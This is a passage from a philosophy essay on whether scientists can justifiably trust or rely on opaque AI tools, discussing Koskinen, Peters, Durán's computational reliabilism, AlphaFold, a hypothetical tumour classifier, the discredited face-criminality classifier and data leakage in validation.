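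Koskinen made the demand more specific in a reply, *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024). Peters quotes and answers its main passages in *Living with Uncertainty*. Koskinen argued that somebody must be able to describe, on request, the basis of the classifications and the criteria for individual ones. A researcher who sorts a large data set with an opaque classifier cannot do this. The researcher therefore cannot guarantee that the value-laden choices hidden in the sorting are acceptable, and colleagues have no rational grounds for trusting the researcher about them. In response to the worry about excuses, Koskinen said that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for such tools, but that they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility", which is roughly the ability to vouch for how the tool reaches its results.

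Peters replies that human classifiers can't give the guarantee either, since irrelevant features may influence them without their noticing. He imagines a neuroradiologist who reads a patient's brain scans as showing Alzheimer's disease. She points to plaques in a particular region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier classifications were highly accurate. If that is enough to justify her conclusion publicly, then a training history, accuracy figures, and software that highlights the parts of the image that mattered most could in principle justify a classifier's conclusion too. If it isn't enough, human science doesn't meet the standard either.

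Two of the radiologist's three reasons are about her rather than the patient, and a well-tested classifier can clearly match those. The third, the plaques she points to, is different because her colleagues can look at them and judge for themselves whether they support the diagnosis, whatever went on in her head. If software highlights a region of a scan, they can look there too, but this only helps if they see something they recognise as a sign of disease. When a classifier picks up patterns that no human reader can see, the highlighted region gives them nothing to judge. So I think Koskinen is right that there is a difference here, although it is smaller than she suggests. Trained readers also make some calls just because a scan looks wrong to them, and scientists use such calls as data, usually after a second reader repeats some of them.

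Peters objects that Koskinen describes him as if he thought a good accuracy record were enough for trust. He also wants experts to validate the model, scientists to help design it, developers to keep monitoring it, and explanations of its outputs that are faithful enough for the purpose. How faithful they must be may depend on what is at stake in the study. He also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so research that meets his conditions with an opaque model could deserve trust, though perhaps somewhat less than research done entirely by people. Koskinen's argument treats grounded trust as something a researcher either has or lacks, and it is much weaker if that is wrong.

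### AlphaFold2 as a counterexample

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, rejects the idea that someone must vouch for a tool's inner workings. His counterexample is the 2021 version of the structure predictor AlphaFold2. He thinks scientists are right to rely on it even though nobody can say everything the network learned in training. He argues that relying on an opaque system requires the system to be reliable but does not require trust in it. Whether scientists should rely on it depends on whether researchers have compellingly shown by experiment that it is reliable in the context in question, and whether those researchers are trustworthy and did the tests properly.

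This account still requires trust in people, because somebody has to run the tests and report them honestly. But the biologist only has to trust the evaluators about how often the tool is right, and such evaluators are much easier to find than someone who can be trusted about why it is right. The account also fits the paracetamol case, where doctors trust the people who ran the trials.

I think this objection to Koskinen's general claim works. If scientists reasonably depend on even one opaque tool in the context of justification, then dependence without an expert who understands the tool isn't always blind. She could reply that the evaluators vouch for AlphaFold2 only on the proteins they tested, and that the biologist's enzyme wasn't among them. That is a real limit on what tests can show about new cases, but it would also apply to a transparent tool tested only on other proteins.

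AlphaFold2 may be an unusually convenient example, though, because biologists mostly agree on how to measure the distance between a predicted structure and the experimental one. Scoring a prediction rarely requires weighing one person's interests against another's. Koskinen's worry about hidden value choices applies more strongly to a classifier.

### A balance of errors that nobody chose

Suppose a research group has 10,000 archived scans and wants to know whether a common drug raises the risk of a certain tumour. The group uses a neural network that gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and the software reports a tumour whenever the score is above 0.5. Nobody discussed that cut-off, which was the default, and the training procedure had counted every mistake as equally bad.

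Say that 200 of the scans show tumours. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The classifier might then perform as follows:

| Cut-off | Tumours found | Tumours missed | False alarms | Share of flagged scans that are healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 98 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 10 | 980 | 84% |

Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 would catch 30 more tumours but raise 882 more false alarms, or about 29 for each extra tumour. So anyone who chooses 0.5 over 0.2 is acting as if missing a tumour were less than about 29 times as bad as raising a false alarm. In a clinic, that could easily be the wrong balance. For the drug study, it may well be the right one, because 84% of the scans flagged at 0.2 would be healthy, which would make any difference between patients who took the drug and patients who didn't harder to detect.

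Anyone who has a set of scans with known diagnoses can measure both kinds of error and move the cut-off, without knowing how the network works inside. Peters therefore seems right about the overall balance between the errors. The developers could have chosen that balance and didn't, so they are responsible for it in an ordinary way, and the research group is responsible for not having asked. A person who reads scans also has some such balance, and probably couldn't put a number on it.

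There may be no single right answer for a clinic either. According to Stanford HAI, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argued in *Nature Medicine* that diagnostic AI should adapt to the individual patient's attitude to risk. Patients differ, for example, in whether they would accept an unnecessary biopsy for the sake of certainty. On their view, even a developer who chose 0.5 after long thought would have made a choice that belonged to the patient.

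The case gets harder if the mistakes are concentrated in one type of tumour. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed tumours are of a rare, fast-growing kind that hardly appeared in the training images. The totals in the table stay the same, but the classifier is nearly useless for the patients who most need it, and it could hide the drug's effect completely if the drug causes that kind of tumour. The group will find this out only if someone breaks the results down by type of tumour, and they can't check every possible breakdown, which could also include age, sex, scanner, hospital and many other factors.

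Koskinen's demand for stated criteria makes most sense here. A radiologist who explained what she looks for might reveal that she would overlook the rare kind, and nobody can confidently get such an explanation from the classifier. Peters would rightly point out that the radiologist may be wrong about her own criteria, and that developers can search for the features that drive the classifier's decisions, remove bad ones and retrain it. Still, asking an expert what she looks for is an easy way to find problems that nobody thought to test for, and the research group can no longer do this.

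On Ortmann's view, the group should ask whether trustworthy people have shown the classifier to be reliable for this kind of study. Reliability here has more than one measure, and deciding that 80% detection and 1% false alarms are good enough is a value judgement, as is deciding which subgroups to examine. The group therefore has to trust the evaluators' values as well as their honesty. This looks a lot like the thick trust that Koskinen says science needs, except that it is trust in the people who test the tool.

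### A scientist and her tool as one agent

If an AI tool cannot be held accountable, perhaps a larger unit that includes it can. Koskinen considers three versions of this idea, all from philosophers who study how people think using objects such as notebooks and instruments.

Ronald Giere held that thinking can be spread across people and machines while responsibility stays with the people. The Hubble telescope and its staff produce knowledge together, but only the staff deserve praise or blame. This fits the necessary trust view well as long as somebody can make sure that each piece of equipment works properly. According to Koskinen, nobody can do this for an essentially opaque AI tool. The tool then becomes a "quasi-agent", which does work that scientists previously accepted only from responsible people.

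Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow that a person and an instrument can form one extended agent, but only if the person can notice and respond when something goes wrong, even if she isn't watching all the time. Koskinen objects that a scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but could miss an equally serious error that was less conspicuous.

She seems to assume that monitoring a process requires understanding it, which I doubt. The research group could have a radiologist reread a random sample of scans every month, and would find many errors without knowing what caused them. But when errors are rare, the radiologist has to reread many scans to find them. In the example above, the classifier passed 9,742 scans as healthy, and 40 of those (about 0.4%) showed tumours. A random sample of 100 of them would contain no missed tumour about two times in three.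 To expect to find ten, the radiologist would have to reread over 2,400. So monitoring can meet Palermos and Pritchard's condition, but only if the group rereads enough scans.

Andy Clark drops the monitoring condition. He argues that people don't monitor their own memories as they use them, so it is inconsistent to demand that someone monitor an instrument that has become part of her mind. Koskinen replies that Clark himself expects people to take care when they first adopt a tool, and nobody can fully do this with a tool that not even its developers understand. Koskinen also points out that, for Clark, something counts as part of a person's mind only if she more or less automatically endorses the information it provides, and careful scientists don't treat AI outputs that way. Oddly, this implies that a scientist who accepts every output of a classifier comes closer to forming a single agent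 with it than one who checks.

Even if we call the scientist and the classifier one agent, her colleagues have to decide whether to believe its reports, and they will still want to know how often the classifier is wrong and on which scans.

### Trust in the organisation behind the model

Bruynseels and colleagues recommend using "trust" for people and the organisations they work in, and "reliance" for models, including models that act as agents. A model has no good will and makes no commitments, so "trust in AI" can at most mean indirect trust in the people who built it, run it or use it. They think the distinction is important because blurring it makes it unclear who is responsible when something fails.

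Bruynseels and colleagues think relying on such a model differs from relying on a thermometer. A researcher who queries a curated protein database can trace each answer back to particular records and experiments, but she often can't trace the answers of a model trained on the same data. And because people can ask one model many different questions, good performance on some doesn't guarantee good performance on others. They therefore propose a "thick" kind of reliance. The user expects the output to be dependable, and also expects the designers to have built in acceptable values and the accepted procedures of the field, much as a driver expects a car with sensors to warn her before she hits a pedestrian.

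Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an organisation. Katherine Hawley, whose account of trust centres on commitments, thought that people only rely on groups. She argued that a company can't take anything personally, so it can't respond to trust with gratitude or resentment as a person can. Matthew Bennett answers that groups can make commitments, keep or break them, and change course when people complain. Bruynseels and colleagues side with him. This position is convenient because large companies build many of the models, and no single employee could vouch for all the work.

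However, the organisation may not deserve the trust. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, warn of institutional opacity and discuss how institutions that have become untrustworthy might regain trustworthiness. Bruynseels and colleagues add that companies often don't say how they trained a model, so their secrecy adds to the model's own opacity.

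A developer's trustworthiness is also only indirect evidence about the model. If a company is honest and takes safety seriously, the research group has reason to think the company tried to avoid serious errors and would report any it found. But the company could still have missed the rare tumours. In the tumour case, this approach is useful for working out who should have set the cut-off and who should apologise for the default, but much less useful for deciding whether the group should believe its list of tumours.

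### Knowledge that no human has

Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge at all. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. Most users take these structures at face value, and when drug developers do run experiments later, they are usually testing the drug and not the structure. She sets out three claims that each look plausible but can't all be true:

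- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- A prediction that nobody has tested is not scientific knowledge unless it follows in the right way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge can't be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

The claims conflict because, according to Zakharova, nobody knows a general principle of protein folding. If AlphaFold derives its predictions from such a principle, the principle is inside the network, where no human can read it. She keeps the first two claims and gives up the third.

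She defends the claim about untested predictions with examples. Scientists know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, because the prediction comes from a known theory. Someone who holds a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose, however bad the odds. And if a guru had an excellent record of guessing future Nobel Prize discoveries, nobody would call the guesses scientific knowledge. She concludes that a record of success is not enough, and that AlphaFold's predictions need a principle behind them.

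Zakharova argues that a principle can be scientific knowledge even when no human knows it. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who treats scientific knowledge as belonging to science as a whole. Bird's conditions are that the item can be stated as a claim, that science has ways to filter out falsehoods of that kind, and that other research can use it. A textbook in a library can contain scientific knowledge while nobody is thinking about what it says. Zakharova goes further, holding that the item could be unreadable to any human so long as it performs its function in the wider system. AlphaFold's predictions meet the conditions because scientists have published evaluations of them, checked them against other tools and built on them. She thinks the hidden principle does too, because it drives the predictions.

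Zakharova's case depends on AlphaFold having learned something like the real principle of folding. She allows that it may instead use shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold in nature, and leaves the question for another investigation. If it does use shortcuts, then by her own second claim its untested predictions are not scientific knowledge. She considers a weaker version of that claim, on which a prediction could count as knowledge if it came from enough data by methods that are good at filtering out falsehoods. She rejects this version because it only restates that AlphaFold is reliable. I don't find that a strong objection, and the weaker version doesn't require crediting science with a principle that nobody has seen.

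The lottery comparison is also a bit unfair. Every ticket has the same odds, but AlphaFold's output depends on this enzyme's sequence and would probably have been different for another sequence.

Song (2026) also looks to the wider system, arguing that AlphaFold's reliability comes from how the model and its predictions are connected to other scientific products and communities, not from mere correspondence to external objects. These connections do make it more likely that somebody will discover a mistake. But if the pocket isn't there, the biologist's compounds won't bind, however many laboratories use the database.

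Bird's conditions raise the right question about the tumour classifier, which is whether anything in the system would filter out its error about the rare tumours. Published evaluations that report only the totals would not filter it out. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that relying on opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. This is compatible with acting on the output, since a doctor can have excellent reason to order a biopsy when a classifier flags a scan, even if the doctor does not know that the patient has a tumour.

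### Words and beliefs

Some of these disagreements are mostly about words. Nickel would say that the biologist trusts AlphaFold, and Bruynseels and colleagues would say that she relies on it, but both could accept that it is not a moral agent and that she should look at its test results before using it. Whether a scientist and her classifier make up one agent or two things is also mostly a question of words. The choice of words doesn't change how likely the pocket is to exist, but it can have other effects, e.g. talk of trustworthy AI may lead people to forget that a company is responsible for the AI.

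The argument about responsibility is also partly about words. After their exchange, Koskinen and Peters agree that developers are morally responsible for opaque tools. They still disagree about whether a developer who has tested and adjusted a classifier, but can't state its criteria, can vouch for its results.

That disagreement affects what a researcher may believe. If Ortmann is right, researchers may treat a classifier's list of tumours as data, with the measured error rates attached, once trustworthy people have tested the classifier well enough. If Koskinen is right, the same test results would not justify accepting the list until somebody could say what the classifier counts as a tumour, and researchers would do better to have people read the scans in the meantime.

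My view is closer to Ortmann's, with a reservation about errors that nobody has looked for. Koskinen calls reliance on opaque tools blind, but a group that has measured how often its classifier is wrong, and on which kinds of scan, knows quite a lot about its reliability. The group doesn't know how well the classifier does on kinds of scan that were missing from the tests, and it can't find out by trusting the developers or the evaluators.

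## Reliability without understanding the mechanism

A research group can measure its classifier's errors without knowing how it works. Process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, explains how those measurements could be enough to justify trusting the classifier. The theory holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. People relied on their eyes long before anyone knew what a retina does, and a reliabilist would say that most of their beliefs about the trees in front of them were justified.

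The simplest form of the theory doesn't even require the believer to know that the process is reliable. If AlphaFold is reliable for enzymes like the biologist's, she is justified in believing the predicted structure, even if she has never seen a test result. Philosophers call such theories externalist, because something the believer isn't aware of can justify a belief. This suits opaque tools, but it won't satisfy a referee who wants to know why she thinks the tool is reliable.

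### From simulations to machine learning

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapt Goldman's theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. A researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, without having to follow the millions of steps that led to it. But anyone who says the simulation is reliable has to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing people at random. If the random-number generator produces patterns, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reliable methods ends.

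They list four sources of reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. They think verification and validation are usually the strongest and expert knowledge rather weak, since experts can be idiosyncratic. For climate science they reverse the order, because there is too little data for thorough validation.

Not all of this carries over to machine learning. A programmer can check whether a simulation's code correctly solves the equations it is based on, but there are no equations for what a tumour looks like against which to check a trained classifier. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, therefore widens the account to cover algorithms in general. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs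 most of the time, where "true" means good enough for the purpose. To achieve this, its developers must have specified, coded and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators.

Durán contrasts this with justification by transparency, which requires showing how the algorithm got from input to output. He also says that reliability is a propensity and not just a track record. A reliable instrument would usually give the right answer over a suitable range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet.

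The indicators fall into three types. The first is technical performance, which covers accuracy, data handling, benchmark tests and the treatment of errors. Durán's clearest example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

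The second type is fit with scientific practice and theory. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system from the company BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help patients, and it picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The system searched a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán compares it with an imaginary version that finds the same drug from patterns in data alone. He thinks the real system's output is better justified, because biologists already had reasons to accept many of the relationships it used.

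Durán's third type is social assessment, meaning debate, replication and criticism by the relevant communities. After the baricitinib proposal, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The proposers largely accepted the concern, and laboratory work on the drug continued. Durán says communities use such debates to settle how much evidence to require and which errors to tolerate in their field.

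Baricitinib is a slightly awkward example, though, because doctors no longer need to rely on the algorithm once they have good trial results. In this respect it is like the chemist's molecule that Koskinen exempts from her argument.

Durán's definition also leaves unclear whether the indicators are evidence of reliability or part of what reliability is. Suppose a careless student builds a classifier that happens to be right 99% of the time on every kind of scan. If the indicators are only evidence, the classifier is reliable, but nobody has much reason to think so until somebody tests it. If they are part of the definition, it isn't reliable at all, which seems odd. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes the indicators as evidence that later findings can overturn. This is the more plausible reading.

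### The face classifier

Durán's main test case is a neural network that seemed to recognise criminals by their faces. Wu and Zhang (2016) describe the experiment and answer its critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, of whom 730 had been convicted or were wanted by the police and 1,126 were men Wu and Zhang took to be non-criminals. The best of their four classifiers labelled 89.51% of the photographs correctly and had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.954.

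The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases. Like the tumour classifier, the network gives each photograph a score and needs a cut-off to turn that score into a label. The ROC curve plots the share of criminals correctly flagged against the share of non-criminals wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen criminal's photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

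For example, suppose three criminals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-criminals score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The criminal scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a criminal and a non-criminal, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier gets only four of the six men right, an accuracy of about 67%. Durán takes the AUC of 0.954 to mean that Wu and Zhang's network classified about 95% of faces correctly, which confuses AUC with accuracy.

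Neither figure gives the probability that a flagged man is a criminal, which also depends on how common criminals are. Wu and Zhang calculated this probability themselves to calm their critics. They assumed that 0.36% of men are criminals and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Among 100,000 men, it would then flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals.

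This would make the network useless to the police, but Wu and Zhang were making a scientific claim. They said that the faces of non-criminals resemble one another more than the faces of criminals do, and called this a law of "normality". To rule out overfitting, in which a model memorises chance patterns in its training data, they retrained the classifiers on randomly assigned labels. Average accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. They concluded that only a real difference between the two groups could explain the original result.

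The two groups of photographs probably did differ, but the difference need not have had anything to do with criminality. The criminals' photographs were government-issued and came from the police, while the others came from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. Shuffling the labels mixes the two sources, so it removes any difference in how the photographs were taken as well as any difference between the men. Coin-toss accuracy on shuffled labels therefore can't show which difference the network had used.

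Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed that a classifier can reach high accuracy because its photographs come from different sources. They trained a simple classifier to separate police mugshots from photographs in a public collection of faces, and it classified 95.86% of unseen images correctly. They then ran it on 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The mugshots had been used in an earlier study of criminal faces that reported 97% accuracy. They object that a difference in source could explain that result, and they make the same objection to Wu and Zhang's study.

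Wu and Zhang had tried to remove traces of the camera by cropping the faces, evening out the lighting and adding visible noise to the images, and the network still got 77% right. But these steps don't remove differences in why the photographs were taken. A man posing for his employer's website may smile a little. The angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was on average about 20% smaller in the criminals' photographs, as one would expect if the other men were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang said they had controlled for smiles but not for subtler expressions. They also had no data on income or social class, and suspected that accuracy would drop if they controlled for these.

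The labels would have been a problem even with better photographs. Bowyer and colleagues imagine pictures of one man before he thinks of a crime, after he commits it and after a court convicts him, and ask which picture is the first that should be labelled criminal. What counts as a crime also varies between places and over time. If a network could predict convictions from carefully matched photographs, that might be because judges are harsher on people with certain faces. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth about who is a criminal.

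Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing the network's verdicts, however accurate it is, because its categories have no connection to criminology, psychology or law. His conclusion is right, but "however accurate" is hard to reconcile with his own definition, under which a network that gave true outputs about most men would be reliable and its outputs justified. A simpler reason not to believe the verdicts is that Wu and Zhang never measured the network's accuracy on men whose photographs came from the same source. An expert in criminology could have told them that they might need to.

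Durán also uses the case to argue that transparency doesn't help, since it only reveals the functions that produced the output. But discovering that the network was responding to slight smiles would have been a very good reason to reject the claim. He acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of after-the-fact explanations could make a similar point.

### Reliable over which cases?

The face classifier was reliable at sorting photographs from Wu and Zhang's two sources, and probably unreliable at sorting Chinese men in general. A process is reliable only over some class of cases, and any single output belongs to both of these classes and many others. Reliabilism has no rule for choosing which class to use, which epistemologists call the generality problem.

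A reliability figure for a very broad class of cases leaves out differences that matter. The tumour classifier's 80% detection rate, for example, is a poor guide for a patient whose family history makes the rare, fast-growing kind likely. But a class can also be too narrow. In the narrowest one, which contains only this patient's scan, the classifier is either 100% or 0% reliable, and no one can tell which without already knowing the diagnosis.

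Ferrario and colleagues make reliability relative to a task and to the kinds of cases in which people use the tool. This rules out some classes of cases, but a task such as "find tumours" still leaves many to choose from. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, concede that computational reliabilism doesn't specify the range of cases over which a model is reliable, and say that people have to work this out for each application. One of their examples is a neural network that replaced part of a climate model. It worked well until the sea surface had warmed by more than 4 degrees, beyond the temperatures in its training data.

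Biologists have good reason to expect AlphaFold 2 to predict folds accurately, even if they don't know what the network does inside. They already have examples of nearly all the folds that single protein domains take, so a new protein is seldom very different from everything in the training data. But biologists need more than the fold. AlphaFold 2 didn't learn from the small molecules that bind to proteins. It can correctly predict the shape of a haemoglobin chain even though, in nature, the chain never takes that shape without its haem group. Folds of single-domain proteins may therefore be the wrong class of cases for judging whether a pocket is open when a drug arrives.

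A researcher should probably use the narrowest class that accounts for known differences in the error rate and still contains enough test cases. These aims conflict because narrower classes contain fewer cases. If a classifier is right on all 1,000 test scans, researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. If only ten of those scans show the rare tumour, they can be 95% confident only that its error rate on that tumour is below about 26%. Someone also has to know which differences are likely to matter, which requires an understanding of tumours, though not of the network.

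Assessing reliability also requires choosing what to count as the process. Goldman's theory is about processes that produce beliefs, and a doctor's belief usually comes from the doctor and the software together. Ferrario and colleagues propose to assess the whole team. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that in prediction tasks people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. So a doctor can use a highly reliable classifier and still form beliefs that are less reliable than its outputs.

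### Indicators that disagree

Durán admits he has no rule for ranking the indicators or for settling conflicts between them. One of his examples is a model that predicted the risks of pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but doctors found it absurd. They assumed the model compared patients who received the same care, whereas care varied with a patient's medical background.

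Specifying the prediction's purpose resolves this conflict. The prediction correctly forecasts how asthmatic patients will do with the care they usually get, but it is dangerous as a reason to give them less care. Other conflicts are harder to resolve. If a model does very well in tests but contradicts an accepted theory, one physicist may distrust the model and another the theory, and both can claim to be following computational reliabilism. Ferrario and colleagues say that the weights depend on the context and on the community's aims and values, which describes the disagreement without resolving it.

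A defender can reply that human science has no formula for this either, since referees have no scale for trading off a large sample against an implausible mechanism. That is fair, but it means computational reliabilism works better as a list of things to look into than as a pass-or-fail test. The social indicators can also mislead for a while. The mugshot study with 97% accuracy had passed peer review, and its authors agreed to retract it only later.

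In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three other problems. The first is how an indicator justifies a belief about an output. Durán says he won't discuss how indicators confer reliability. For some indicators the answer is easy, since a test on a random sample directly estimates how often the outputs are right. Good documentation or a well-qualified team makes errors less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

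Alvarado's second challenge is that an artefact's internal features may be essential to its reliability. Durán presents his account as external to the algorithm, but his second type of indicator includes whether the developers built accepted concepts and causal structures into the algorithm. He could answer that people can know what went into an algorithm without tracing how it produced a particular output. That answer works for BenevolentAI's network of known relationships, but less well for a deep network whose developers put in little besides data.

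The third challenge concerns opacity about errors. A reliabilist can say that people can count errors without explaining them. But the group can't use a count from one set of cases to predict where the next errors will be. Knowing what caused the earlier ones helps a lot with that.

### Is a track record enough?

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) calls any attempt to justify reliance on a tool by its past success alone "brute inductive". He argues that the record of deep learning in general is no help, because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away. A particular model's record on test data kept apart from its training data is more relevant but still not enough. Training often yields many models that do equally well on the test and then behave very differently in use. Also, in some fields unusual cases are individually rare but so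 varied that together they are common, and a test set will have missed many of them.

This is convincing against anyone who relies on a test score alone. Wu and Zhang had such a score. Durán would say that he doesn't rely on a score alone, since he treats reliability as a propensity and looks at other indicators too. But people can't observe a propensity directly, so they infer it from a record and some reason to think that new cases will be like the old ones.

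This reason doesn't always have to come from insight into the model, though Duede seems to think it does. Suppose the group with 10,000 archived scans picks 400 at random, has radiologists read them, and finds that the classifier was wrong on 8. If the radiologists are right, the error rate for the whole archive is probably between 1% and 4%. This holds regardless of how the network works or how strange the unusual scans are, because every scan had the same chance of being picked. The sample doesn't show which of the remaining scans the classifier got wrong, or how it will do at another hospital, where the group would need a new sample or a good reason to think the scans are similar.

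### Duede on instruments and experts

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he argues that this justification isn't of a familiar kind.

Duede first considers instruments. Some, such as Geiger counters, work by a physical process. A particle of radiation knocks electrons loose in a gas, and these knock more loose until the charge is measurable. This has to happen if the voltage is high enough. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure, and scientists rely on them because they know the mathematical principles behind it. Duede argues that a deep network fits neither description, because its output comes from a learned function rather than a physical link to the thing it describes, and nobody knows what principles, if any, that function follows.

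Trusting an expert is also different from trusting a network. Duede follows Hardwig in holding that a physicist may believe a theorem on the strength of a mathematician's credentials, but only because other mathematicians can examine the proof. Nobody can examine a network's reasons for its outputs, even if it has something like reasons. Duede sets aside whether experts are honest or accountable, so his argument is separate from Koskinen's complaint that reliabilism leaves out responsibility.

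Duede's own examples weaken his argument about instruments. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their telescopes magnified. People used litmus to test for acids for centuries before modern chemistry, and scientists first relied on mercury thermometers because the mercury's expansion matched temperature closely. Users had tested these instruments and learned roughly when they worked. Duede replies that a physical process works the same way whatever anyone believes about it, while a network is a mathematical function. But a trained network whose settings nobody changes is at least as constant as mercury. It is also part of a physical chain. In tumour imaging, for example, the tumour affects the scanner, which produces the image that the network scores.

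A better reason for treating networks differently is that their behaviour between tested cases is hard to predict. Mercury expands smoothly, so a thermometer that is right at 10 and 20 degrees will be nearly right at 15. Buijsman and Durán mention that changing a few pixels in a picture of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon. Thermometers also have limits that indoor use wouldn't reveal, since mercury freezes at about −39 °C. But a thermometer has to be checked over only one variable, temperature, rather than the thousands in an image.

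Duede's point about experts is more convincing when they argue from evidence that others can inspect than when a radiologist makes a call just because a scan looks wrong. Colleagues can judge such a call only by how often the radiologist has been right, and they can judge a classifier the same way.

Duede is right that neither kind of justification fully applies to deep learning, but he hasn't shown that scientists need a new kind. He himself sees promise in studying networks through observation and experiment, which is also how people learned what early telescopes could do. The main difference is how much testing a network needs and how cautiously scientists should extend the results to new cases.

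## Validation: comparing a tool's outputs with the world

How much testing a tool needs depends partly on what a researcher does with its output. If the biologist measures the structure before making any compounds, a wrong prediction wastes one measurement. But if the prediction is her only published evidence for the pocket, her readers need to know how often such predictions are right.

### Hypotheses and evidence

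In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show how well the evidence supports those ideas. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream isn't evidence for the ring, but it doesn't count against it either, because chemists accepted the ring for other reasons.

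Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a network's opacity is mainly a problem when scientists treat its outputs as findings. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic number called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that some link existed. They found that three geometric measurements accounted for most of the accuracy and used these to formulate a conjecture. They eventually proved a corrected version of it, and others can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

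A tool used in this way only has to make suggestions worth following up. If one in 20 of its suggestions works, compared with one in 1,000 compounds picked at random, the tool is very useful to a chemist who can test compounds cheaply. But its suggestion isn't enough to show that a particular compound works, because 19 in 20 don't.

Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, uses the distinction between discovery and justification to argue that scientists should use black-box AI only for discovery. One of his arguments is that nobody can say how such a system reached its output, so the output can't justify anything. This is close to Koskinen's demand for stated criteria, and a reliabilist would reject it. His other argument is that judging an idea by its origin commits the genetic fallacy. But people believe a thermometer reading because of where it came from. Mizrahi comes close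 to granting this when he says that Kekulé's dream doesn't count as justification because dreaming isn't a reliable method. By that standard, the output of a tool with a good enough record could count.

Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, points out that people already rely on AI outputs before anyone has confirmed them. Some backcountry skiers, for example, plan their day with forecasts from GenCast, an AI weather model, before they can check whether it snows. He presents this as an objection to Duede, whom he takes to confine AI to discovery. This reading isn't quite fair, because Duede accepts that scientists sometimes treat outputs as findings, and gives protein structure prediction as an example. Duede doubts that past accuracy alone can justify such outputs, but whether it can must depend on how good the tests are.

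Some uses of AI fall between the two contexts. A crystallographer's X-ray data lack some of the information needed to work out a protein's structure, and a roughly correct model can supply it. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases in which crystallographers successfully used a predicted structure as that model, including some where every model based on known structures had failed. The prediction is a hypothesis that the crystallographer tests by using it, because the method depends on a close match to the real structure.

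### Held-out tests and leakage

The standard way to test a machine-learning model is to set aside some of the data before training and see how well the model does on that part. The result is a fair estimate only if no information about the set-aside data gets into the training. Letting such information in is an error called data leakage.

Training and test data can easily overlap in studies of brain scans. Each scan consists of many slices, and a researcher who wants to detect Alzheimer's disease may shuffle all the slices and hold out a fifth of them for testing. Most patients then have slices in both the training and test sets. The model can do well on the test by recognizing quirks of each patient's brain, or of the scanner on that day, without having found any sign of the disease. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues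 in which accuracy was 94% when they split the data by slice and 66% when they split the same data by patient.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have collected cases like this from many fields. They sort them into three broad kinds:

- The researchers don't keep the training and test data fully apart. Splitting scans by slice is one example. Another is filling in missing values using both sets together.
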